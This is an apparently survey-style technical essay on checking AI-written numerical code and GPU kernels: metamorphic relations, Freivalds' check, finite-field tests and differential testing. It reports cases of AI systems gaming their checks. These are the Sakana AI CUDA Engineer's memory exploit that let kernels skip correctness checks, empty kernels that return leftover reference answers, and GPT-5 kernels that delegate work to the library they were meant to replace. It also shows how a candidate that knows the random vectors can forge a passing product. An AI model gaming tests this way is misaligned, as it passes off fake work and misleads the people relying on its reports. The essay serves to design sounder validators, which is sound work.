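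A filter can remove some of these invented properties. In *Effective LLM Code Refinement via Property-Oriented and Structurally Minimal Feedback* (2025), a separate tester derives properties from the task description and discards any that contradict known correct examples. This can remove false properties but not weak ones, because a condition that is always true never contradicts an example.

An agent can still propose properties for its own code if it writes them from the specification before any code exists and cannot change them later. The tester can then check the properties against programs that return zeros, a constant, or their input unchanged. If one of these programs satisfies every property, the set needs another property before anyone rewards an agent for passing it.

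## Metamorphic relations and checks with a proven error bound

A metamorphic relation is a check that compares two or more outputs, unlike a property such as "each row sums to one", which can be checked on a single output. For example, sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x, so a tester can run a sine program on 0.7 and on π − 0.7 and compare the answers without knowing the correct value. Similarly, adding the same constant to every input in a row leaves the output of softmax unchanged, because it multiplies every exponential and their total by the same factor.

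*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed the method for programs whose answers are hard to check. One example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points, x and y, in a network. Confirming that a route is the shortest is difficult, but if every link works in both directions, the distance from x to y must equal the distance from y to x. If the reported route passes through v, the distances from x to v and from v to y must also add up to the distance from x to y. This second relation takes its new inputs from the program's own answer, so a test that has passed leads to new tests.

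A 2026 survey, *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, describes a metamorphic relation as a necessary property of the intended function. Many incorrect programs may also satisfy it.

### What the zero function satisfies

A program that returns only zeros passes any metamorphic relation that requires two outputs to be equal, one output to be a multiple of another, or some outputs to add up to another. For example, a sine program that returns 0 for every x satisfies sin(x) = sin(π − x). A softmax kernel that writes zeros satisfies the softmax relation, and a route finder that returns 0 for every distance satisfies both of Chen and colleagues' relations.

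Code that returns only zeros also passes more reliably than correct code, because rounding can make correct code break a relation. At x = 10⁻¹⁰, fp64 arithmetic gets π − x wrong by up to about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. The correct sine there is only 10⁻¹⁰, so sin(π − x) and sin(x) can differ by about three parts in a million. In bf16, neighbouring numbers near 100 are 0.5 apart. Adding 100 to inputs of 0.1 and 0.4 therefore gives 100 and 100.5, which widens the gap between them from 0.3 to 0.5 and changes the output of a correct softmax.

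The tester can avoid that false reject by using whole numbers from 0 to 10, which bf16 can add to 100 exactly. The relation can then catch a softmax that overflows in fp32 because it computes e¹⁰⁰ directly instead of subtracting the largest input first.

To exclude the zero function, a tester needs an anchor, meaning at least one output that the tester knows independently. One anchor is sin(π/2) = 1. It may not be enough, since a program that always returns 1 satisfies both this anchor and the symmetry relation. Adding the relation sin(3x) = 3 sin(x) − 4 sin³(x) excludes that program, but a program that computes sin(5x) still passes all of these checks. The tester can exclude it with a second anchor, the fact that sin(x) is almost equal to x when x is small. In exact arithmetic, only a correct program then passes, because the tripling relation extends the known values near 0 to every other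 x.

An anchor at a fixed input is also easy to recognize. Code that returns 1 at π/2 and 0 everywhere else passes the first anchor and the symmetry relation.

### Relations between distributions

Two related runs of a randomized program give different numbers even when the program is correct. In 2007, Ralph Guderlei and Johannes Mayer proposed statistical metamorphic testing, which runs the program many times on each of two related inputs and uses a hypothesis test to compare the two sets of outputs. In a companion paper that year, *Testing Randomized Software by Means of Statistical Hypothesis Tests*, Guderlei, Mayer and colleagues note that testers had previously applied hypothesis tests only where theory supplied values for the output distribution. Statistical metamorphic testing does not need those values because it compares the two sets of outputs with each other.

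Suppose a sampler takes a mean and a standard deviation and should return normal draws. Doubling draws with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and then adding 3 should give the same distribution as draws with mean 3 and standard deviation 2. With 1,000 independent draws from each setting, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at a significance level of 0.001 rejects if the distance between the two samples is above about 0.087. The limit was 0.062 for 1,000 draws compared with a known distribution. Lowering the two-sample limit to 0.062 takes 2,000 draws from each setting, four times as many in total.

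Like any hypothesis test, this comparison has a significance level and a power, and it also has the anchor problem. A sampler that always returns the mean gives 3 in the first case and 2 × 0 + 3 = 3 in the second, so it passes every time. A sampler that draws from a uniform distribution with the right mean and standard deviation passes as often as a correct one. The anchor here has to be a whole distribution, so the tester can compare the draws at mean 0 and standard deviation 1 with the normal distribution, then use the relation to check other settings.

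### Testing AI-written optimization models

Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, apply metamorphic relations to code from language models. The models read a word problem, such as how to meet demand at the lowest cost, and translate it into equations for a solver. Each number in the text has a role, and the roles imply relations:

- Raising a capacity cannot make the best result worse.
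- Swapping all the numbers of two interchangeable products leaves the best result unchanged.
- If the problem becomes impossible when a capacity is zero, the solver must report that it is impossible.
- If every requirement is zero and the problem only involves costs, the lowest cost is zero.

These tests raised no false alarms on 326 correct models. An earlier method, which flags a model if an extreme change to a capacity moves the result by less than 5%, flagged 54.9% of the same models. A correct model can fail the earlier method because it has spare capacity. Li and Hai's tests caught 56.1% of the main kinds of planted error. They also caught 40.4% of the planted errors that left the best value unchanged, which a comparison with the correct value would miss. Testing one model took about 25 solver calls and 14 milliseconds.

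Some of the relations can miss degenerate code. For example, a model that ignores the stated capacity and uses a hard-coded number satisfies the first relation, because its result stays the same when the capacity changes and so never gets worse. The tests that set a number to an extreme value can expose this error.

Li and Hai also prove that their tests cannot detect a model that multiplies every cost by the same positive factor. Their only anchor is a cost of zero, which the multiplication leaves unchanged, and fixing the scale requires a nonzero anchor. They call this blind spot harmless because the best decision stays the same. That is fair if the user wants only the decision, but the reported cost would be wrong.

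The tests avoid false alarms only if the roles are right. When a language model extracted the roles from the text, the tests flagged 155 models whose final value was correct. Only about a quarter of those flags revealed a real fault, and most of the others came from misread roles. Using the tests to choose among several candidate models did no measurably better than a majority vote.

*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) uses twelve checks, most of which compare the kernel with a reference. Two of the checks compare the kernel's own results with each other. One requires five repeated runs to give identical bytes, and the other compares the kernel's gradients with the change in its output after a small change in the input. A kernel that returns zeros for its output and its gradients passes both checks.

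*LARK* (2026) observes that metamorphic tests and other stricter checks catch more errors in AI-written kernels but still cover only the inputs tried. A few operations have checks with a proven limit on how often a wrong output can pass.

### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds found a fast way to check whether a matrix C is the product of two n × n matrices A and B:

1. Draw a vector r whose entries are 0 or 1 with equal probability.
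2. Multiply B by r, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by r.
4. Reject C unless the two vectors are equal.

This takes about 3n² multiplications, while computing the product the ordinary way takes n³. For n = 4,096, that is about 50 million instead of 69 billion.

A correct C always passes, and a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/2. To see why, let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has a nonzero entry, say in row j and column k. Entry j of Dr is that nonzero entry times rₖ, plus terms that do not involve rₖ. Once the other entries of r are fixed, entry j of Dr can be zero for rₖ = 0 or for rₖ = 1, but not for both. At least half of all vectors r therefore expose the error. With 20 independent vectors, a wrong product passes every check with probability at most 2⁻²⁰, less than one in a million.

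Ji, Mascagni and Li (2017), in *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification*, give an example that can be worked by hand. Writing each matrix row by row, let A = [2, 3; 3, 4] and B = [1, −6; 1, 6]. The correct product is [5, 6; 7, 6]. Suppose a fault swaps its columns, so that the program returns C = [6, 5; 6, 7]. There are four possible vectors:

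| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | passes |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (6, 6) | fails |
| (0, 1) | (6, 6) | (5, 7) | fails |
| (1, 1) | (11, 13) | (11, 13) | passes |

Ji and colleagues use this fault to show the weakness of an older method that compares row and column sums. The swap leaves these sums unchanged, so that method never detects it. Comparing row sums is the same as using r = (1, 1) every time.

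The bound holds for every wrong matrix, however the candidate produced it, so a search cannot find one that passes a trial more than half the time, as it could with an ordinary statistical test. If an agent makes 1,000 submissions and the test draws 20 new vectors for each, the chance that any wrong product passes is below 0.1%.

That protection disappears if the candidate knows the vector. The candidate can then compute A(Br) with little work, put the result in one column where r has a 1, and fill the other columns with zeros. For r = (1, 1), the matrix [11, 0; 13, 0] passes. A candidate that knows all 20 vectors can construct a wrong matrix that passes all 20 trials, with far less work than computing the full product. The validator must therefore draw the vectors after the candidate has returned C, from a generator whose seed the candidate cannot read. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive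 Proof* (2026) requires the same order when a person checks a product supplied by a language model.

### What rounding does to the bound

In floating point, A(Br) and Cr usually differ slightly even when C is as accurate as it should be. The check then needs a tolerance, and the bound of 1/2 no longer covers errors that the tolerance hides. Veit (2026), in *Kernel Contracts*, measured this by damaging one entry of a correct fp32 product and checking it with 20 vectors. He repeated the test 40 times for each size of error on three kinds of chip:

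| Size of the error, relative to the detection limit | Damaged products caught |
|---|---|
| 0.1 or 0.5 times | 0% |
| 1 times | 60–82% |
| 1.5 times or more | 100% |

More trials do not help with the small errors, because a single wrong entry adds either its whole error or nothing to the result.

A tolerance that looks strict can allow a large error in one entry. Suppose A and B are 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of standard normal draws, and the tester accepts a difference between A(Br) and Cr whose norm is up to 10⁻⁴ times the norm of A(Br). The product's entries are typically about 64 in size, while A(Br) has a norm of about 185,000, so the limit is about 18. A candidate can therefore get one entry wrong by 18, more than a quarter of its typical size, and pass every trial.

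The tolerance in this example is looser than fp32 needs. With 16,384 × 16,384 matrices, Veit found an average rounding error of about 2 × 10⁻⁴ in entries of typical size 128, or less than two parts in a million.

Ji and colleagues replace the zeros and ones in r with normal draws. In exact arithmetic, a wrong product then passes with probability zero. If the tester allows each entry of the result to differ by up to t, the probability of passing one trial is at most

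2Φ(t/s) − 1

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and s is the norm of the row of AB − C with the largest error. The bound is 0.8% when s is 100 times t, 68% when s equals t, and almost 100% when s is a tenth of t.

The tester can also remove the rounding by using the small whole-number matrices described earlier. The validator can then do its own arithmetic in 64-bit integers and require exact equality. This restores the full bound, but only for such matrices.

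For large matrices, the check is fast enough to run on every product in normal use, so no input goes unchecked. Veit timed the check on an NVIDIA H100, multiplying by ten random vectors at once. In fp32, it took 185% as long as the product itself at n = 1,024, 8.1% at n = 4,096 and 0.48% at n = 32,768. In bf16, the figure at the largest size rose to 2.69% because the product runs much faster. For small matrices, computing the product a second time is quicker than checking it.

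*Maverick* (2026) points out that the method saves nothing when a program multiplies a matrix by a single vector, because the check then takes about as much computation as the multiplication.

### A linearity test that accepts zero

Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld proved a bound for the metamorphic relation f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). A function is linear in their sense if this equation holds for all x and y. Their test draws x and y at random, runs the program on x, y and x + y, and checks the equation. If the program differs from every linear function on at least a small share ε of the inputs, each trial fails with probability at least proportional to ε, as *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) states the result.

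A program that keeps passing is therefore probably close to some linear function, but it may be the wrong one. The zero function is linear, and so is a matrix-product kernel that returns half the right answer or multiplies by the transposed weights.

Devadas and Rubinfeld (2014), in *A Self-Tester for Linear Functions over the Integers*, show how to add an anchor. Their program should multiply any n-bit number x by a fixed number b. Besides the additive relation, the tester draws a random x and checks that

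P(x) + P(2ⁿ − x) = b × 2ⁿ

where P is the program. The tester can calculate the right-hand side by shifting the binary digits of b. The zero program fails whenever b is not zero. If the program is wrong on at least an eighth of the inputs, 96 trials of this check and about 709 of the additive relation catch it with probability at least 3/4, however large n is.

They also describe a tester that accepts any linear function. It takes b from the program's own output for 2ⁿ, so a program that always returns 0 passes with b = 0.

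The same trick can hide an anchor in a test of a GPU kernel that multiplies an input matrix by a weight matrix W. The right output for the identity matrix I is W, but a kernel could check for I, return W, and return zeros for every other input. The tester can instead draw a random matrix R, run the kernel on R and on I − R, and check that the two outputs add up to W. Neither input looks unusual, and a kernel that returns zeros for both inputs fails the check. Using small whole numbers again avoids rounding.

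Linearity can also protect a user from a program that fails on some inputs. To find f(x), the user draws a random r, runs the program on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. If the program is wrong on 1% of inputs, this gives a wrong answer at most 2% of the time, even for an x that the program always gets wrong. This requires x + r to have the same distribution as r, which is exactly true when addition wraps around, as it does for fixed-size integers. *Distribution-Free Testing of Linear Functions on R^n* (2019) reviews how later researchers extended linearity testing to rational and real numbers.

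### Exact tests in a finite field

Another way to avoid rounding is to run the calculation in a finite field. The simplest finite fields contain the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is prime, and every result is replaced by its remainder after division by p. Addition, subtraction, multiplication and division by nonzero numbers are exact. With p = 7, for example, 3 × 5 = 15 leaves a remainder of 1, so dividing by 3 is the same as multiplying by 5. Two programs that compute the same formula in a different order get identical results, so the test needs no tolerance.

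The Schwartz–Zippel lemma limits how often two different polynomials agree by chance. If their difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree d, and the tester draws each input independently and uniformly from a set S of field values, then

P(the two agree) ≤ d / |S|

where |S| is the number of values in the set. Suppose a program should compute (x + y)z but computes xz + y. The difference is y(z − 1), which has degree 2. With p = 227 and inputs from the whole field, the wrong program passes one test with probability at most 2/227, or 0.9%. Freivalds' bound is the case of degree 1 with two possible values, which gives 1/2.

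The difference has to be nonzero in the field, as well as in ordinary arithmetic. For example, a program whose answer exceeds the correct one by 227x passes every test with p = 227. If an agent could exploit this, the tester should choose the prime at random from a large set after the agent submits its program.

The lemma covers polynomials, and ratios of polynomials once the tester multiplies out the denominators. It does not cover ReLU or the maximum of a row, because they depend on which numbers are larger, and a finite field has no ordering that is consistent with its arithmetic. Square roots are also a problem because only about half the numbers in the field have one, and the exponential function has no direct equivalent there.

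Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) found a way to include one exponential in the tests for *Mirage*, which searches for faster GPU programs equivalent to a given one. The tests use two primes, p and q, where q divides p − 1. Mirage calculates ordinary values modulo p and exponents modulo q. It replaces eˣ with ωˣ, where ω is a random number whose q-th power is 1 modulo p.

This preserves the rule that multiplying two exponentials adds their exponents. For example, let p = 7, q = 3 and ω = 2, so that ω³ = 8, which is 1 modulo 7. Adding the exponents 2 and 2 gives 4, which is 1 modulo 3, so the result is 2¹ = 2. Multiplying the exponentials gives 2² × 2² = 16, which is also 2 modulo 7. The result is defined only modulo p, but exponents are needed modulo q, so it cannot be used in another exponent. The method therefore allows at most one exponential on any path from an input to an output.

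The bound is weaker than the one for polynomials. If the difference between two programs contains k separate exponential terms, a wrong program can pass one test with probability up to about 1 − 1/k. For k = 10, it would take about 130 tests to reduce a wrong program's maximum chance of passing them all to one in a million.

Mirage runs only one test, with p = 227 and q = 113, and compares every number in the output. The theorem requires dk⁴ to be less than q, where d bounds the degree of the polynomials, so with these primes it covers at most three exponential terms. Wu and colleagues have not seen a wrong program pass and consider the test sufficient during the search. They plan to add a check with the full guarantee for the final program. Mirage's search only combines standard operations, so these results are weak evidence that the test is sufficient for an agent that can write arbitrary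 code.

A finite-field test checks a program's formula but does not check how accurately the program evaluates it. The kernel mentioned earlier with the numerically inaccurate variance formula would pass, as would a kernel that secretly uses fp16. The test also needs a finite-field version of each operation. Wu and colleagues wrote these versions for Mirage's operations, but an ordinary GPU kernel written by an agent does not come with them.

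### Which numerical code has such a check

Gasieniec (2016), in *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products*, writes that checking an output should cost substantially less than recomputing it. Several common operations in linear algebra meet that standard:

| Operation | Cheap check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix product | Freivalds' check | Errors below the tolerance |
| Solving Ax = b | Put x back into the equations | In an ill-conditioned problem, x can be far from the true solution |
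| Factoring A into triangular matrices L and U | Compare Ar with L(Ur) for a random r | L = I and U = A pass, so the tester must also check that both are triangular |
| Convolution with many filters | Add up the outputs with random weights and compare with one convolution by the combined filter | Errors below the tolerance |

Substituting x back into the equations tests backward error, so it can accept an inaccurate solution. It still rejects a solver that returns zeros, unless b is zero. Chen and colleagues also recommend checking the metamorphic relation that swapping two equations should leave the solution unchanged. A solver that mishandles some orderings may solve the original system correctly and fail after the swap.

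These checks cover matrix products and convolutions, which account for most of the arithmetic in neural networks, but not most of the different operations that a kernel author has to write. Softmax, ReLU and the maximum of a row have no check that takes much less computation than repeating the calculation. This hardly matters for small test inputs, because a tester can quickly repeat the calculation with trusted code.

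Fast kernels often combine several operations, which can make a check unusable. For example, Mirage's best program for a common pair of steps, normalization and then a matrix product, does both in a single kernel. If a kernel computes ReLU(AB) without writing out AB, the validator has no product to test with Freivalds' check, and it cannot apply the check to the final output because ReLU is not linear. Choosing inputs that make every entry of AB positive would make the check usable again, but a kernel that leaves out ReLU would then pass.

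A proof can cover some of these combined kernels. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) presents Volta, a tool that proves two GPU kernels equivalent, and applies it to kernels written by people, compilers and language models. Volta can handle convolutions, matrix products and several forms of attention. Veit notes that its proofs treat the numbers as real numbers, so a kernel can pass and still lose too much accuracy to rounding.

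## Differential testing against a reference implementation

Most numerical operations have no check with a proven error bound, so testers usually compare the candidate with a second program. In differential testing, they run two or more programs that should do the same job on the same input and compare the outputs. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how engineers at the computer maker Digital used this method on C compilers. They generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers, and treated any difference in the results as a possible bug, so nobody had to work out by hand what each program should print.

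Two C compilers can produce different results and both be correct, because the C standard leaves some choices open. Rounding also causes harmless differences, so the engineers printed floating-point numbers to only a few digits. They examined each remaining difference to see whether it exposed a fault. The engineers discarded tests on which all the compilers agreed and drew no conclusions from them.

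A validator for agent-written code does draw a conclusion from agreement, because it accepts a candidate whose outputs match the reference's. That requires three assumptions:

1. The reference is right.
2. Its errors are independent of the candidate's, so the two rarely make the same mistake.
3. The candidate cannot obtain the reference's answer without doing the computation.

### References that round

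A reference that runs in the same precision as the candidate also has rounding errors. If e is the reference's error and t the tolerance, a candidate that passes can be wrong by as much as t + e, and a perfectly accurate candidate fails whenever e is larger than t. Running the reference in fp64 makes e negligible for most problems.

Shi's bf16 calculation, in which PyTorch's result was 24% too high, shows both effects. Suppose the oracle allows a relative error of 1% and has no absolute tolerance:

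| Candidate's output | Compared with PyTorch in bf16 (0.0018158) | Compared with fp64 (0.00146491) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00146484 | 19% off, fails | 0.005% off, passes |
| 0.0018158 | exact match, passes | 24% off, fails |

Testing against the bf16 reference fails the accurate kernel and passes one that reproduces the reference's error. That may be what the tester wants if the new program has to reproduce an old one's behaviour, which McKeeman gives as one use of differential testing. The fp64 reference is better for judging accuracy.

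Both programs must start from the same rounded inputs. The nearest bf16 number to 0.1 is about 0.1001, so if the fp64 reference receives 0.1, the candidate's measured error will include a 0.1% difference caused by input rounding. The validator should draw the inputs in bf16 and then convert them to fp64, which is exact.

Higher precision cannot correct a wrong formula or settle an unclear specification. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes a task that requires a program to decide whether an angle is smaller than π − ε. Some programs checked whether the angle on the other side, 2π minus the first, was larger than π + ε. The two conditions are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the task supplied a comparison function that treats numbers as equal if they differ by less than a relative tolerance. If ε is 1, the thresholds are about 2.14 and 4.14,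 so the second comparison allows almost twice as large a difference. In borderline cases the two methods gave different answers, and the reference's answer was counted as correct.

### Separately written programs that fail together

The assumption of independent errors is older than language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority answer. Some engineers also proposed testing safety-critical software by writing two versions and treating an output as correct whenever both agreed. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

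Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 yes-or-no outputs was wrong.

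Every program was right on more than 99% of the inputs, but at least two failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, about 127 joint failures would have been expected, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

Program 3, from the University of Virginia, failed on 0.23% of all inputs but on 35% of the inputs where program 20, from the University of California, failed. An engineer who used one to check the other and assumed that their failures were independent would have underestimated the rate of joint failures by a factor of about 150. A differential test would still catch joint failures where the two programs gave different wrong outputs, so 35% is an upper limit on the share of program 20's failures it would miss.

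Some of the shared faults were numerical. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. The cosine is almost flat near zero. Angles of 0.001 and 0.002 radians differ by a factor of two, but their cosines differ by only 1.5 millionths, so a comparison with limited precision can treat them as equal. Knight and Leveson attributed this fault to a poor understanding of numerical analysis, and did not blame the specification for any of the shared faults. The fault made each of the four programs fail on 71 to 206 inputs, but it made two or more fail together on only eight.

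Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with coding agents. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to get 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 tests:

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested on a million inputs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs with no failures | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
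| Number expected if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |

Most of the agents' shared failures came from one geometric mistake. The program had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which depends on the smallest circle that encloses them. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three points, which can be far larger. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest enclosing circle has radius 5, but the circle through all three has radius 13.

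Changing the programming language did not remove the mistake. Of the 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Since the outputs are yes-or-no values and the cause is usually the same, comparing the two programs in those 81 pairs would probably not reveal the fault.

Using several programs helps with mistakes that only one of them makes. Ron and colleagues took a majority vote within every possible set of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a set of three. But one program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures, and without it the average for single programs would have been about 173. The worst set of three still failed on 419 inputs, because at least two of its programs shared a fault.

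### Mistakes that language models share

Studies of question answering suggest that the overlap extends beyond this task. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company overlapped more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Replacing both models with more accurate ones may therefore reduce errors but make the remaining ones more alike.

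More recent studies found at least as much overlap in errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 usually found among human forecasters.

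Multiple-choice questions offer only a few wrong answers, so these figures probably overstate how often two generated programs would return the same wrong number. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) points out that measures of diversity in generated code do not show whether the programs fail independently.

Shared errors matter most when a model also writes the reference, as it might for an operation that no library offers. Kim and colleagues measured a similar effect by using one model's answers to grade other models. The grader overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models because it rejected right answers where its own were wrong.

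Test feedback can remove any independence the candidate had from the reference. If the reference is wrong on some test input, a correct candidate fails there, and an agent that revises its code until it passes will reproduce the reference's mistake. A tester who must rely on a generated reference should therefore first check it against cases with known answers, such as three points whose smallest enclosing circle is obvious.

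An incorrect reference is a smaller concern for KernelBench tasks, because the reference is a PyTorch program that also serves as the specification, and PyTorch's operations have had many users. The weak point has been keeping the reference's answer separate from the candidate.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer. The system uses language models to translate PyTorch code into CUDA, NVIDIA's language for GPU programs, and then uses evolutionary search to look for faster versions. The company reported that the system's kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch on common operations. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) report a median speedup of 1.52 on the 186 of KernelBench's 250 tasks where the system at least matched PyTorch. They also released more than 17,000 kernels that they described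 as verified.

Outside users tested the kernels within days and could not reproduce some of the speedups. One of them, @main_horse on Twitter, helped establish that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported the finding on 24 February.

Sakana AI had acknowledged the exploit by the same day. Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, quotes the company's statement, in which it apologized, said the system could also find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks, and promised to revise its results. The exploit affected "a number of cases" according to the statement and "a small percentage of cases" according to the revised paper, so the exact share is unclear. In their later work on robust-kbench, Lange and colleagues also excluded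 the flawed tasks, which halved their average speedup.

Before the announcement, Sakana AI had discarded some results because the system had reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run. The paper also describes checks of the top kernels on a range of inputs. These precautions closed one route to the reference's answer, but the system could still obtain it another way.

### How an empty kernel returns the right answer

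The flaw that Baronio and colleagues found in KernelBench, where a candidate's output could land in memory that still held the reference's answer, lets even an empty kernel pass:

1. The validator runs the reference, which writes the correct answer into a block of memory.
2. The validator saves a copy of the answer and releases the block without erasing it.
3. The candidate asks for a block of the same size for its output and receives the one just released.
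4. The candidate writes nothing and returns the block.
5. The validator compares the block with the saved copy and finds no difference.

Stanford Scaling Intelligence, which created KernelBench, lists such empty kernels among the common hacks it has seen. A tighter tolerance or new input values would not catch them, because the leftover answer is correct for whatever input the reference has just processed.

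This can happen by accident. A student in Knight and Leveson's experiment forgot to set a function's result in one branch, so the function returned whatever value was left in memory. That value was often acceptable, and the program failed on only 607 of a million inputs.

Each of the usual remedies leaves a gap:

| Remedy | Why it works | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Run the candidate before the reference | The correct answer does not exist yet | An answer remains from an earlier round with the same input |
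| Overwrite the memory before the candidate runs | An empty kernel has no answer to return | The validator misses a block |
| Run the two programs in separate processes | The candidate cannot read the reference's memory | Both processes can read a file that holds the answer |

A validator that overwrites memory should fill it with NaN, because NaN fails every comparison with a number. If it fills the memory with zeros, an empty kernel can return an array of zeros and pass KernelBench's softmax task.

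An exact match with the reference can be a warning sign. A kernel that adds numbers in a different order from the reference will usually differ from it in the last digits, whereas a kernel that returns the reference's own output, left over in memory, will match it bit for bit. But some correct kernels also match exactly. The fastest recommender kernel that Agarwal and colleagues verified, at 6.9 times the baseline's speed, matched exactly because it mainly copies entries from tables.

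Hardware limits provide a check that needs no reference implementation. Stanford Scaling Intelligence gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in bf16 on an NVIDIA H100. The product takes 137 billion operations, and the chip can do at most about 990 trillion a second, so a kernel that does them all needs at least 0.14 milliseconds. Moving the data takes at least 0.03 milliseconds, but this can overlap with the arithmetic. Comparing a kernel's running time with this minimum would expose an empty kernel but, as with the softmax kernels, could miss one that skips only part of the work.

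### Kernels that call the library they should replace

Even in a separate process, a candidate can delegate its work to the reference's own library, the code it was supposed to replace. If it makes the same library call as the reference, their outputs can be identical, so neither different inputs nor a tolerance of zero will reveal the delegation.

Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, saw six forms of it when they trained GPT-5 to write kernels in Triton, a Python-based language for GPU programs. Their first defence starts at the program's entry point, follows every name that the code mentions, and requires at least one custom kernel among them. The last column applies that rule to each form:

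| What the program does | Caught by following names |
|---|---|
| Calls the library and contains no custom kernel | yes |
| Defines a custom kernel but never mentions it again | yes |
| Calls the library, then copies the result with a custom kernel | no |
| Uses custom kernels only to add zero or multiply by one | no |
| Runs a custom kernel and ignores its output | no |
| Puts the custom kernel in a branch that never runs | no |

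The rule misses the last four because in each the program mentions a custom kernel. Tehrani and colleagues therefore have a second copy of GPT-5 read each program that passes and look for these patterns or new ones. A validator could also record which GPU kernels actually run. This would reveal the branch that never runs and, in the other cases, show that the library does the main computation.

Without such checks, their reward, like the one Baronio and colleagues used, would have favoured delegation over a slower but genuine kernel. The checks set the reward for detected delegation to zero.

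As with lower precision, whether delegation counts as cheating depends on the task. Agarwal and colleagues found that transformer language models spend 80–86% of their runtime in matrix products and attention kernels that specialists have already optimized. Someone who only wants a fast program should let the agent call those kernels, but a benchmark that tests kernel writing has to forbid it.

### Giving both programs the same random numbers

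A randomized candidate and its reference normally give different outputs even when both are correct. To avoid this, the validator can draw the random numbers once and pass them to both programs as part of the input. Each output is then a fixed function of the input, so the validator can compare the two directly.

Giving the candidate and the reference the same random numbers makes some faults much easier to find. Suppose the reference simulates a fair coin by returning heads when a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.5, and a faulty candidate returns heads when it is below 0.51. The two disagree on 1% of flips, so 230 flips have a 90% chance of including a disagreement. Counting heads took about 52,000 flips to detect the same fault with the same power. A correct candidate never fails if it uses the numbers in the same way as the reference. Samplers that always return zero or read from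 a stored table would fail almost at once, because they ignore the numbers they receive.

Correct code can appear to have large errors if the reference and the candidate use different random numbers. Many KernelBench tasks involve a neural network layer, such as a convolution, whose weights start as random numbers. Agarwal and colleagues at first did not reset the seed before building each model, so the reference and the candidate had different weights. As a result, three correct convolution kernels appeared to have errors of about 140%.

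That figure is what two unrelated outputs would produce. If two large arrays are independent, and their entries average zero and have the same typical size, the squared norm of their difference is the sum of their squared norms. The norm-wise error is therefore √2, or 141%, whereas an array of zeros would give 100%. A tester who sees a value near 141% should suspect mismatched random numbers before a bug in the kernel.

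Resetting the seed gives both models the same weights only if both create them in the same order, so copying the reference's weights into the candidate is safer. Agarwal and colleagues ran a handwritten kernel they knew to be correct through their whole test procedure, which exposed four of the ten measurement errors they made during the project.

### When the candidate uses random numbers differently

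Shared random numbers have the same weakness as a fixed seed, because a correct program may use them differently from the reference. For example, if the reference returns heads when the number is below 0.5, a program that returns heads when it is 0.5 or more is just as fair but disagrees on every flip. The task can prescribe how to use the numbers, but this rules out algorithms that might be faster.

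If the task doesn't specify a method, the tester has to compare output distributions. If theory doesn't give the correct distribution, the tester needs a two-sample test against draws from the reference. For the 0.51 coin, this test takes about 104,000 flips from each program.

A two-sample test assumes independent samples, so the two programs must use different seeds. With the same seed, a candidate that calls the reference's own generator would return the same draws and pass every time, even if the reference were faulty.

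A validator can first compare the candidate's outputs with the reference's on shared random numbers, and run the two-sample test only if the outputs disagree. This quickly accepts correct candidates that use the random numbers the same way the reference does. But the validator then rejects a wrong candidate only if it also fails the two-sample test, and a simulated coin flip with a small enough bias will usually pass that test.

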